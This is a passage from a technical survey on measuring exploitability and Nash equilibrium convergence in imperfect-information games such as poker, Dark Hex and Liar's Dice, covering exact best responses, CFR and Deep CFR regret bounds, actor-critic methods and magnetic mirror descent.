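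Let x and y be the two players' lists. Player one's expected payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrix A holds the payoffs weighted by the chance probabilities. If y is fixed, the product Ay gives the weighted payoff of each of player one's sequences, summed over everything player one cannot see. The program then works back through player one's information sets and chooses the best action at each. This step takes time proportional to the number of information sets, which can be far smaller than the number of histories. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, has about 20 billion histories but only 6 million information sets.

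Rudolph and colleagues use the sequence form in exp-a-spiel, the software they wrote for their comparison of learning algorithms. It computes exact exploitability in five games. Two are Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice each. The other three are new here:

- Dark Hex, on a 3×3 board, has 6.1 million information sets. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges and the other the left and right edges, and neither sees the other's pieces.
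- "Abrupt" Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn, has 23.3 million.
- "Abrupt" Dark Hex has 27.3 million.

The largest game for which they found exact results in earlier work on learning algorithms was a small version of Liar's Dice with 24,576 information sets.

Storing the matrix A would take too much memory, so exp-a-spiel generates its entries as it needs them. In the board games, it divides the work by the first two moves, giving 81 openings that processor threads can evaluate in parallel. The threads use 18 separate memory buffers to avoid overwriting each other's results. In Liar's Dice, all bids are public and all dice are rolled at the start, so the program can work through public states much as in poker.

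An evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. On a 24-core server, evaluating Liar's Dice with two four-sided dice per player took 0.45 seconds, compared with 527 seconds for the general-purpose routine in the OpenSpiel library. That routine ran out of its 256 gigabytes of memory on all five larger games.

In ordinary Dark Hex, Rudolph and colleagues also found a deterministic strategy with which the first player always wins. They confirmed this without a best-response calculation, by checking that the strategy wins every game against an opponent that moves uniformly at random. Such an opponent tries every possible line of play with some probability, so if it never wins, no other opponent can.

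### Evaluating a neural network

The best-response algorithm needs a table of action probabilities at every information set, but a neural network computes these probabilities only when given a description of the situation. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes a program that builds this table. For each information set in the game, the program feeds the player's past observations and actions to the network, rules out illegal moves, and records the probabilities of the legal ones. For abrupt Dark Hex, this would take about 27 million network queries.

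The table has to include situations that rarely occurred in training, because a best response may lead to them. Once the table is complete, the calculation is exact for the strategy it contains. The program lists chance events with their true probabilities instead of sampling them. If both players move at once, the program treats the moves as consecutive but leaves the first player's move out of the second player's information set.

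Holeček and Lisý train their strategies largely in games simulated by a learned model, but they compute the best response in the true game. In Leduc poker the model made mistakes, such as dealing both players the same card, so a strategy could have a small loss in the simulated game and a large one in the real game.

Some learning methods produce several networks and have the player pick one at random before each game. Averaging their action probabilities at each information set would give the wrong table. For example, suppose one network checks every Queen and then calls any bet, while the other bets every Queen but would fold if it had checked. A player who has checked a Queen must be using the first network, so the table should show a call every time, not half the time. Averaging the networks' sequence-form lists x gives the correct result.

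### The limits of exact computation

The table compares how long an exact best-response calculation takes in different games. The times for the first four games come from Rudolph and colleagues' 24-core server, and the time for limit hold'em is Johanson and colleagues' total for a single processor.

| Game | Information sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | 24,576 | 0.04 seconds |
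| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 76 days |
| No-limit hold'em | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ | Infeasible |

Limit hold'em is exceptional because its rules allow all four of Johanson and colleagues' shortcuts, and because the strategies they tested came from abstract games with at most hundreds of millions of information sets, so looking up a probability was fast. Filling in a table of probabilities from a neural network would be much slower. At a million queries per second, covering all 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets would take about ten years, unless the network treated equivalent suits alike. No-limit hold'em has about 2 × 10¹⁴⁷ times as many information sets as the limit game, so faster hardware would not make the computation feasible.

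The exact loss can also be infeasible to compute in smaller games. Holeček and Lisý call exact NashConv intractable in Battleship on a 5×5 board and in 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. For these games they trained opponents against the finished strategies, which gives only a lower bound on NashConv. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports exploitability for Leduc poker, 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, but only match results for Battleship and no-limit hold'em.

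Even recent work that covers many games often measures exploitability only in the smallest ones. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested game-playing programs written by language models on more than 400 games, but computed exact exploitability only in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice.

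## How counterfactual regret bounds the utility loss

A best-response calculation measures the loss of a finished strategy. With counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard algorithm for solving poker games, the loss is guaranteed in advance to fall below any chosen level after enough iterations. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR and proved this guarantee for two-player zero-sum games.

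The proof relies on regret. Suppose the players have played T rounds, using the profile πᵗ in round t. Player i's total regret is what it would have gained by using the best single fixed strategy in every round:

Rᵢ = max over πᵢ′ of Σₜ [uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(πᵗ)].

The average regret is Rᵢ/T. Even Leduc poker has far too many fixed strategies to track a regret for each one, so CFR keeps a regret for each action at each information set.

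### Counterfactual regret and regret matching

The counterfactual value v(I, a) of an action a at an information set I is the sum of the player's expected payoffs from taking a in each history in I, weighted by the history's reach probability as in the best-response algorithm. The value is called "counterfactual" because the weight leaves out the probabilities of the player's own actions, as if the player had been trying to reach I. The player's later decisions follow its current strategy, unlike in a best-response calculation.

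Let v(I) be the average of these values under the player's current action probabilities. The instantaneous counterfactual regret of action a is then

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I),

and the cumulative counterfactual regret R(I, a) is the sum of r(I, a) over all rounds so far.

CFR usually chooses the next strategy by regret matching, which gives each action with positive cumulative regret a probability proportional to that regret and gives all other actions zero probability. If no action has positive regret, all actions get equal probability.

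In the first iteration on Kuhn poker, both players choose every action with equal probability. If player one has a Jack and bets at its first decision, player two folds half of the time and calls half of the time, so player one loses half a chip on average. If player one checks instead, it loses 5/4 chips on average, partly because it sometimes calls a bet with the Jack. Player one gets the Jack in a third of all deals, so the counterfactual values are −1/6 for betting and −5/12 for checking. Their average is −7/24, so betting has a regret of +1/8 and checking has a regret of −1/8. In the second iteration, player one therefore always bets with a Jack at this decision.

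The strategies at the other information sets change at the same time. Player two now calls every bet with a King or Queen and bets after every check. If player one checks with the Jack and player two bets, player one folds. Bluffing with the Jack therefore loses two chips, while checking loses one.

| Iteration | Action | Probability | Counterfactual value | Instantaneous regret | Cumulative regret | Next probability |
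|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 1 | Check | 1/2 | −5/12 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| 2 | Bet | 1 | −2/3 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 2 | Check | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 5/24 | 5/8 |

The probability of bluffing goes from 1/2 to 1 and then to 3/8. In equilibrium it is at most 1/3.

Regret matching works because it limits how fast the regrets can grow. The products of each action's positive cumulative regret and its next instantaneous regret always sum to zero, because the action probabilities are proportional to the positive regrets and the average instantaneous regret under those probabilities is zero. In the second iteration above, for example, the sum is 1/8 × 0 + 0 × 1/3 = 0. The sum of the squared positive regrets therefore grows in each round by at most the sum of the squared instantaneous regrets, which is at most |A|Δ² for |A| actions and a payoff range of Δ. After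 T rounds, no cumulative regret at the information set can exceed Δ√(|A|T), so the bound on the average regret there shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

### From information sets to the whole game

Let R⁺(I) be the largest cumulative regret of any action at I, or zero if all of them are negative. Zinkevich and colleagues' main theorem is that

Rᵢ ≤ sum of R⁺(I) over all of player i's information sets.

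For the proof, let F(I) be the most the player could have gained over the T rounds by changing its strategy at I and at all its later information sets, measured with the counterfactual weights.

1. If the player has no decisions after I, then F(I) is the largest R(I, a).
2. If it does have later decisions, any change consists of a new action at I and new play afterwards. The new action with the old play afterwards gains R(I, a). The new play gains at most the sum of F(I′) over the information sets I′ that can come next. No rescaling is necessary, because the weights at I′ do not depend on the player's own actions. Replacing negative terms by zero gives F(I) ≤ R⁺(I) + the sum of the positive parts of F(I′).
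3. Applying this inequality from the end of the game back to the start replaces every F by a sum of R⁺ terms. Under perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's own actions leads to each information set, so each one enters the sum once. At the start of the game, F is the total regret.

The first iteration in Kuhn poker shows how the bound can exceed the regret. Player one's best response to random play is to bet with every card, which earns 1/2 chip per hand. Its own random play earns 1/8, so its regret is 3/8. The three opening decisions, one for each card, each have a positive regret of 1/8, which adds up to 3/8. But player one also has regrets of 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12 at the three decisions it faces after checking and seeing a bet. The theorem's sum includes these regrets even though a player who always bets never reaches those decisions, so the bound is 19/24, or about 0.79.

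Combining the theorem with the regret-matching bound gives

Rᵢ/T ≤ ΔN√|A| / √T,

where N is the number of player i's information sets and |A| is now the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations.

### From regret to equilibrium

Let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the players' average strategies over the T rounds. A fixed strategy earns the same average payoff against all the opponent's past strategies as it does against their average. The average regrets are therefore

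R₁/T = max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π̄₂) − (1/T) Σₜ u₁(πᵗ)

R₂/T = max over π₂′ of u₂(π̄₁, π₂′) − (1/T) Σₜ u₂(πᵗ).

In a zero-sum game, u₁(πᵗ) + u₂(πᵗ) = 0 in every round, so adding the two equations leaves only the two maxima. These are the best-response payoffs against the average strategies, and in a zero-sum game their sum is NashConv. Hence

NashConv(π̄) = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

If both average regrets are at most ε, NashConv is at most 2ε. Neither player's utility loss can be negative, so each is at most 2ε, and the average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

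The result can fail when the players' payoffs do not sum to zero. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both receive 1 if they both choose A, 2 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If they alternate between both choosing A and both choosing B, each earns 1.5 on average. The best fixed choice, B, would have earned a player only 1 against the other's alternating play, so neither player has positive regret. Under their average strategies, however, each player independently chooses A or B with equal probability and earns 0.75 on average. Switching to B would earn 1, so each player has a utility loss of 0.25. The players earned 1.5 by coordinating their choices, and averaging each player's strategy separately removes that coordination.

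In general, CFR approximates what *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2024) calls a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy. CFR reached a low NashConv in three-player Leduc poker, but the theorem does not guarantee that result.

The proof also requires both players' regrets to be calculated from the same strategy profile in each round. Most fast implementations update player one first, then player two against player one's new strategy. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) reproduces an example by Farina and colleagues in which zero regret under these updates does not produce an equilibrium. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and player one wins a point from player two only if both choose 1. Both players alternate between 0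 and 1. When player two's regret is calculated against player one's next choice, both regrets are zero, but the average strategies have a NashConv of 0.5.

Burch and colleagues show that the bound on NashConv must then subtract the average amount by which player one's payoff improves when it updates its strategy. They prove that CFR updates never make the updating player worse off against the opponent's current strategy, so this extra term cannot raise the bound. The same holds for CFR+, a faster variant that resets negative cumulative regrets to zero after each iteration. In the example, player one's updates sometimes made it worse off, which cannot happen with CFR.

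### Average and latest strategies

The theorem covers the average strategy because regret compares a player's total utility over all rounds with what a single fixed strategy would have achieved. Low average regret places almost no limit on the strategy used in any one round, so the latest strategy can keep changing, as it did for the learners that circled the equilibrium in matching pennies.

As with a player who picks one of several networks at random before each game, the average has to take account of how often the player's own actions lead to an information set. If qᵗ(I) is the probability of the player's earlier actions on the way to I in round t, the average strategy plays action a with probability

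π̄ᵢ(I, a) = Σₜ qᵗ(I) πᵢᵗ(I, a) / Σₜ qᵗ(I).

Steinberger's *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) states that the latest strategy typically fails to converge in ordinary CFR. In CFR+ it often converges in practice, but without a guarantee. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) tests new algorithms on three small games. In these games, the latest strategy is known to stall under clipped regret matching, the rule behind CFR+, or under a predictive version of it.

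Some newer CFR variants do have guarantees for individual strategies. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that, for certain variants, at least one of the first T strategy profiles has a loss of order 1/√T, though it need not be the last. It also proves that these variants keep total regret below a constant, so the loss of the average strategies falls in proportion to 1/T. These results require a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that reaches every decision point.

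### Deep CFR

Ordinary CFR uses tables to store a regret for every action at every information set and visits the whole game tree in each iteration, which is impractical in larger games. Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the tables with neural networks and visits only part of the tree in each iteration.

In each iteration, the program takes each player in turn and makes K partial traversals of the game. It tries all of that player's actions but samples one action wherever chance or the opponent acts. At each of the player's information sets, it records how much better or worse each action did than the current strategy. On average, these samples equal the instantaneous counterfactual regrets divided by the probability that chance and the opponent play the actions leading to that information set. This quantity is called the advantage in reinforcement learning.

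The program stores the samples from all iterations in a memory. After each round of traversals, it trains a new advantage network from scratch to predict the average of the stored samples at each information set. The predictions should be roughly proportional to the cumulative regrets, which is sufficient because regret matching uses only the regrets' relative sizes. The network can also estimate regrets at information sets that the traversals never visited, by generalising from similar ones.

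The guarantee applies to the average strategy, not the latest one, so the program also records the action probabilities that the opponent uses during the traversals. At the end of training, the program trains a separate average-strategy network to reproduce the average of these probabilities.

### The bound for Deep CFR

Brown and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Rᵢ/T ≤ (1 + √2/√(δK)) × ΔN√|A| / √T + 4N√(|A|Δη).

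The part before the plus sign is the ordinary CFR bound multiplied by a factor for sampling noise. This factor shrinks with more traversals per iteration (a larger K) and grows when the bound must hold with higher probability (a smaller δ). The part before the plus sign approaches zero as T grows.

The part after the plus sign comes from the network's errors. Here η is the excess training error, which is the network's mean squared error on the stored samples minus the lowest error any function could achieve. The samples are noisy, so even a perfect network has some error on them, and η excludes that error. T does not appear in this term, so removing it requires a more accurate network rather than more iterations.

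The published error term cannot be quite right. Doubling every payoff doubles the regret and Δ but quadruples η, so the term grows by a factor of 2√2 instead of 2. Measuring payoffs in a larger unit would therefore make the network's errors seem less important. This happens because the proof treats a squared distance between the predicted and average sampled regrets as the distance itself. Replacing η by √η makes the units consistent and keeps the term independent of T. Halving the term would then require reducing η sixteenfold instead of fourfold.

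The proof also assumes that the memory never fills up and that all iterations count equally. In their experiments, Brown and colleagues gave later iterations more weight, and when the memory filled up, they used reservoir sampling to keep a random selection of all samples so far. The bound limits the regret of the strategies played during training, and hence the loss of their exact average. It does not cover the final average-strategy network, which only approximates that average.

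### Results in flop hold'em

Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The game has more than 10⁹ information sets, but their network had only 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR reached a total exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, an average of 18.5 per player. Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) reached 47 at best, an average of 23.5 per player. In this earlier method, each player trains one network to approximate a best response and another to imitate its own average play.

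Deep CFR reached about the same exploitability as a table-based version of CFR that also sampled its traversals and ran on an abstract game with decisions grouped into 3.6 million clusters. Deep CFR visited far fewer game situations, but training its networks took considerable extra computation. It also required none of the poker knowledge used to design the clusters.

The effects of changing Deep CFR's training settings were consistent with the two parts of the bound. Using fewer traversals per iteration slowed convergence but led to the same final exploitability, while using fewer network training steps raised the final exploitability without changing the rate of convergence. Training one network throughout, instead of starting from scratch each iteration, made the final exploitability about 50% higher. When the memory kept only the most recent samples, exploitability began to rise once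 the memory was full.

For full limit hold'em, the paper reports only match results. Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 thousandths of a big blind per game but lost by 11 thousandths to a strategy from an abstract game with 330 million clusters.

### Later versions

Steinberger's Single Deep CFR removes the average-strategy network used in Deep CFR. It saves the advantage network from every iteration, picks one at random before each game, and uses it for the whole game. Later networks are more likely to be picked, to match Deep CFR's weighting. This reproduces the average of the saved strategies exactly, so the only remaining approximation is in the advantage networks. Each network takes up less than 400 kilobytes, so saving 25,000 of them requires about 10 gigabytes.

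Steinberger gave Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR the same advantage networks to compare them fairly. Single Deep CFR had lower exploitability in Leduc poker and beat Deep CFR in a version of flop hold'em with five public cards. Deep CFR's average-strategy network was less accurate later in the game. The absolute differences between the two methods' action probabilities added up to an average of 0.012 at a player's first decision and 0.175 after five player actions. But Single Deep CFR needed to keep all the networks. When it kept only a random selection of up to 1,000, its exploitability in Leduc poker levelled off and fluctuated.

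Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, adapted faster variants of CFR to neural networks. These variants change the cumulative regrets in up to three ways:

- They reset negative totals to zero, as in CFR+.
- They discount old regrets. With Xu and colleagues' main setting, the discount factor is 1/2 in the second iteration but already 100/101 in the eleventh.
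- The predictive version assumes that the next instantaneous regret will equal the last one, and adds it before choosing a strategy.

Each update starts from the previous total, so a network cannot learn the result by averaging samples from all iterations. Xu and colleagues instead train each network on the previous network's output, after resetting and discounting it, plus the new samples. Their programs learn from single complete games and cannot go back and try other actions. This makes the samples noisier, so another network estimates the value of each situation to reduce the noise.

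Xu and colleagues measured exploitability in eight games with between 12 and 81,027 information sets, including Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. Over four runs of 10 million games each, their new methods converged faster than earlier neural versions of CFR in most of the games. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because the researchers tuned two of those methods' settings for low exploitability but took most of the earlier methods' settings from previous work.

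In flop hold'em, the paper measures winnings against five rule-based players instead of exploitability, so these results cannot be compared with the exploitability of 37 that Brown and colleagues reported. The discounted version won 11.6 chips per game on average and the predictive version won 11.3, while a version of Deep CFR that learns from single games lost 7.8. The paper's theorems concern what the networks learn on average and do not bound the regret.

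### Why the bound does not replace measurement

The numerical bounds are usually far too high to be useful. In Kuhn poker, payoffs range from −2 to 2 and each player has six information sets with two actions, so the bound on average regret after one iteration is 4 × 6 × √2, or about 34 chips. Player one's actual regret was 3/8 of a chip.

The gap between the bound and the measured exploitability is much larger in big games. Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR for 2 billion iterations on an abstract version of limit hold'em with 57 million information sets. The resulting strategy's exploitability in the abstract game was 0.0022 small bets per hand (a small bet equals the big blind). For a game this size, the general formula gives a bound of about 53,000 small bets per hand, although a player can lose at most 24. A tighter bound is possible because the probabilities of the possible hands add up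 to one for each betting sequence. This bound depends on the number of betting sequences, about 3,200 per player, instead of the number of information sets. It is about six small bets per hand, still more than 2,000 times the measured value. Both bounds assume that every iteration traverses the full game tree, but the researchers sampled the cards, which weakens the guarantee further.

There are several reasons for the gap between the bound and the utility loss seen in practice. The bound adds up regrets from information sets that no single strategy could all reach. The general formula also allows for the full payoff range at every information set, even those that chance and the opponent almost never lead to. Finally, the bound must hold for any sequence of opponent strategies, including one chosen to cause as much regret as possible, whereas in self-play the opponent is another learner.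 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the error of CFR+ falls roughly in proportion to 1/T in practice. CFR+ was used to solve limit hold'em to within a thousandth of a big blind per game.

For Deep CFR, the error term alone makes the bound unusable. Flop hold'em has about 730 million information sets per player, so η would have to be about 10⁻²⁴ squared big blinds for the published term to be as low as the measured exploitability. η also can't be calculated from the training error, because the lowest achievable error is unknown.

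A program running ordinary CFR could get a much tighter bound by adding up the regrets it has stored. In the Kuhn poker example, this sum was 0.79, about twice the true regret. But the exact average regrets add up to NashConv, and computing them requires a best response to each average strategy. In a game small enough for ordinary CFR, that takes about as much work as one more iteration.

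## Actor-critic learning and the utility loss

CFR and Deep CFR compare several actions from the same situation, so they need a simulator that can go back and try another move. Actor-critic methods can instead learn from games played once from start to finish. The actor is the strategy, usually a neural network that outputs action probabilities. The critic, usually another network, estimates the expected payoff of a situation or an action. The actor is then updated to make actions with above-average estimates more likely.

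Actor-critic methods come from single-agent reinforcement learning, where there is no equilibrium to find. Srinivasan and colleagues connected them to the utility loss by showing that the signal these methods learn from is a rescaled counterfactual regret.

### Advantage and counterfactual regret

Let q(I, a) be the payoff a player expects after reaching information set I, taking action a and then following its current strategy. The advantage of a is the difference between this payoff and the average over the player's current action probabilities:

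A(I, a) = q(I, a) − Σ_b π(I, b) q(I, b).

The counterfactual regret r(I, a) is the same difference calculated from counterfactual values, which weight each history in I by the probability that chance and the opponents lead there. The value q instead weights each history by its probability given that play has reached I. The two sets of weights are proportional:

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a history given I is its reach probability under all players' strategies, divided by the total for all histories in I.
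2. Each of these reach probabilities is the player's own part times the part due to chance and the opponents. Under perfect recall, the player's own part is the same for every history in I, so it cancels.
3. This leaves the part due to chance and the opponents, divided by its sum over I. Call this sum B(I).

Therefore q(I, a) = v(I, a)/B(I), and subtracting the averages gives

A(I, a) = r(I, a)/B(I).

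In the first iteration of CFR on Kuhn poker, betting with a Jack had a counterfactual regret of 1/8. Player one gets the Jack with probability 1/3, so the advantage of betting is 1/8 divided by 1/3, or 3/8. Calculating the advantage directly gives the same result. Betting loses 1/2 chip on average and checking loses 5/4, so the average of the two is a loss of 7/8, which is 3/8 more than betting loses.

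The scale changes much more at information sets that are rarely reached. Suppose player two holds the Queen, faces a bet and calls half the time. Player one bets equally often with the King and the Jack, so calling breaks even on average and folding loses one chip. Player two's strategy therefore loses 1/2 chip on average after a bet, and the advantage of calling is 1/2 chip, however often player one bets.

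| Player one bets its Kings and Jacks | B(I) | Advantage of calling | Counterfactual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1% of the time | 1/300 | 1/2 | 1/600 |

Once player one has bet, folding is equally bad in both cases. But if player one rarely bets, player two can gain only 1/600 chip per hand by always calling, and the ex ante loss is based on this gain.

A program that learns from sampled games restores part of this weighting automatically, because it updates its play at I only when I comes up. I comes up with a frequency of B(I) times the probability that the player's own actions lead to I, so the update is on average proportional to the counterfactual regret times the player's own reach probability. CFR doesn't multiply its updates by this reach probability, so an actor-critic program learns more slowly than CFR about situations that its own strategy avoids.

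### Three update rules

Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, estimates the value of each situation and updates the strategy using only the action the player took. Srinivasan and colleagues instead use a critic that estimates the value of every action, so each update can use all of them. They compare three update rules. In the formulas, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the actor's parameters, and x⁺ is the larger of x and zero.

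- Q-based policy gradient (QPG) moves the parameters in the direction Σₐ ∇π(I, a) A(I, a).
- Regret policy gradient (RPG) treats the sum of the positive advantages as a loss to reduce, and moves in the direction −Σₐ ∇[A(I, a)⁺], with the critic's estimates held fixed.
- Regret matching policy gradient (RMPG) moves in the direction Σₐ ∇π(I, a) A(I, a)⁺. It is QPG without the negative advantages, by analogy with regret matching.

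RPG and QPG are nearly the same rule. With the critic fixed, an advantage depends on the actor only through the average it subtracts. Each action with a positive advantage therefore contributes the gradient of that average, which is the QPG direction, so the RPG update is the QPG update multiplied by the number of actions with positive advantage. In a game with two actions per decision, such as Kuhn poker, the two rules are identical.

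RMPG is slower than QPG to finish learning a clearly correct action. Suppose there are two actions, and the better one is worth D more and has probability p. QPG then follows the gradient D∇p, while RMPG follows (1 − p)D∇p. At p = 0.9, the RMPG update is only a tenth as large as the QPG update.

### The two regret theorems

Srinivasan and colleagues state two theorems for two-player zero-sum games. Both assume an idealised learner that keeps its action probabilities in a table and knows the exact gradient. After each update, the learner projects the numbers at every information set onto the nearest valid probabilities. For example, it projects 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2. The step size in round t is 1/√t.

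In the first theorem, the learner follows the gradient of its expected payoff for the whole game, and every action probability must stay above zero. The total regret after T rounds is then at most

(N/m) × [√T + (√T − 1/2)|A|Δ²],

where N is the number of the player's information sets, |A| the number of actions and Δ the payoff range. The new quantity, m, is the smallest probability, over all rounds and information sets, that the player's own actions lead to an information set. It enters the bound because the gradient contains the player's own reach probability.

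If m stays above a fixed level, the bound on the average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T. But m can shrink towards zero. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium where player one bluffs with a third of its Jacks, player one always bets the King, so it never checks a King and then faces a bet. As a learner approaches this equilibrium, m approaches zero and the bound grows without limit. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest adding random exploration to keep m from shrinking towards zero. But exploration also causes regret, so the learner must gradually explore less.

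In the second theorem, the learner increases the value of each information set separately, as if play had already reached it. This removes m from the bound, leaving

N × [√T + (√T − 1/2)|A|Δ²].

In Kuhn poker, this limits the average regret to about 198/√T chips, compared with 34/√T for CFR.

Both published proofs have a gap. In the proof of the first theorem, the known guarantee for gradient learning bounds a sum of counterfactual regrets, each weighted by the player's own reach probability in that round. Srinivasan and colleagues then divide by the smallest weight to bound the unweighted sum. This step is invalid if the weights change and the regrets have both signs. For example, if an action's regret alternates between −0.1, in rounds with weight 1, and +1, in rounds with weight 0.1, then every two rounds the weighted sum returns to zero but the unweighted sum grows by 0.9. The proof of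 the second theorem has the same problem with B(I), which changes whenever the opponent's strategy does. The theorems may still be true, but the proofs work only if these probabilities stay constant, as they do in a game where each player makes a single choice.

Even if their proofs were complete, the theorems would bound only regret. By the argument that links regret to equilibrium, they would therefore apply to the average strategy, not the current one. In Srinivasan and colleagues' plots for matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, RPG's current strategy circles the equilibrium while its average strategy converges to it.

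### Results in Kuhn and Leduc poker

In their poker experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues nevertheless measured the NashConv of the current strategy. They trained QPG, RPG, RMPG and A2C on Kuhn and Leduc poker, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Because payoffs in poker are noisy, they updated the critic 128 times for each update of the actor. The main baseline was NFSP, for which they plotted the NashConv of the average strategy.

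In two-player Leduc poker, NFSP improved faster at first, but the three new rules eventually reached a similar NashConv. All three converged much faster than A2C. RMPG levelled off early, possibly because its updates weaken as good actions become more likely. Results varied little across five runs (standard deviation 0.02).

The researchers also played the programs against fixed opponents that used the average strategy from 500 iterations of CFR. QPG and RPG scored higher than A2C, and in the long run higher than NFSP. In the two-player games, such an opponent is close to equilibrium, so a program can gain little by exploiting it. A higher score therefore mainly means that the program lost less through its own mistakes.

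The theorems do not explain why the current strategies settled down in these experiments. Unlike the setup in the theorems, the programs used neural networks and sampled games, and the step size fell to zero over 20 million steps. The programs also received an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability across actions. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the bonus as standard practice and found that a weight of 0.1 worked best, but later research suggests that the bonus matters a great deal.

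### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria …*, studied an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which makes this kind of regularisation explicit. At each information set, the next strategy is the π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/c) KL(π, πₜ).

The first term is the expected payoff. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second term pulls the strategy towards a fixed strategy ρ, called the magnet, with strength α. The third term keeps the new strategy close to the current one, πₜ, and c is the step size. A uniform magnet has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

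Matching pennies shows how the magnet stops the cycling. As before, x and y are the players' leans towards heads, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If squared distance replaces the KL divergence, which MMD also allows, the new leans are

(x + cy)/(1 + αc) and (y − cx)/(1 + αc).

Each update therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 + c²)/(1 + αc)². With c = 0.2 and α = 0.2, each update divides the squared distance by 1.04 instead of multiplying it by 1.04, and about 2% of it is left after 100 updates. The latest strategy now converges, so there is no need to store or average old ones.

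Sokota and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the step size is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly each player's incentives depend on the other's strategy, the distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αc per update. In matching pennies L is 1, and the theorem gives exactly the rate above. For sequential games, the proof covers updates to the whole sequence-form strategy, but not the separate updates at each information set that neural-network programs use. Those updates also converged in experiments on small games. MMD was also competitive with CFR at approximating Nash equilibria in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and small versions of Liar's Dice and Dark Hex, which no ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm had achieved before.

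However, MMD with a fixed magnet converges to the equilibrium of a different game, in which players are also rewarded for staying near the magnet. With a uniform magnet, this is a quantal response equilibrium, where each player maximises its payoff plus α times the entropy of its strategy. In a game with a single choice among n actions, entropy is between 0 and ln n. A player at such an equilibrium can therefore gain at most α ln n by deviating, which limits its utility loss. With two actions and α = 0.2, the limit is 0.14.

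A smaller α reduces this bias but slows learning, because it weakens the pull and requires smaller steps. At the largest permitted step size, reducing α tenfold makes convergence about a hundred times slower.

### A comparison of seven algorithms

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that MMD resembles older policy gradient methods, which also maximise expected payoff, encourage entropy and limit the size of each update. Researchers had often used these methods as weak baselines. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the baselines had done badly because of poor settings, and compared seven algorithms:

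- NFSP is based on fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the opponent's average past strategy.
- PSRO is based on the double oracle method. It keeps a growing collection of strategies, finds an equilibrium among them and adds an approximate best response to it.
- ESCHER is a neural version of CFR that learns from sampled games.
- R-NaD changes the rewards to penalise distance from a reference strategy, and periodically replaces the reference with the current strategy.
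- PPO, PPG and MMD are generic policy gradient methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far an update can usefully change an action's probability, and PPG alternates such updates with extra training of the value estimates. The researchers implemented MMD by adding one term to PPO.

They tested 50 random settings of each algorithm, 350 in total, on the five large games for which they had written software to compute exact best responses. They ran each setting three times per game, for a total of 5,250 tuning runs. They then ran each of the five best settings for each algorithm and game ten more times with new random seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Reporting these later runs separately matters because the best of many tuning runs may have been lucky. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole experiment took more than 345,000 processor hours.

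PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did well only in ordinary Dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium and others with the same settings did not. Direct matches gave a similar ranking. MMD averaged between 0.09 and 0.30 points per game against NFSP, where a win is worth 1 and a defeat −1.

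For context, the table gives figures for two of the games. An exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game. The figures for MMD were measured against a trained opponent, so the true values may be higher. The last three rows are for table-based algorithms that traverse the whole game in each of 512 iterations.

| Method | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| MMD with a neural network | about 0.14 | about 0.20 |
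| PSRO, best 10% of settings | 0.79 or less | 0.75 or less |
| Fictitious play, table-based | 0.10 | 0.19 |
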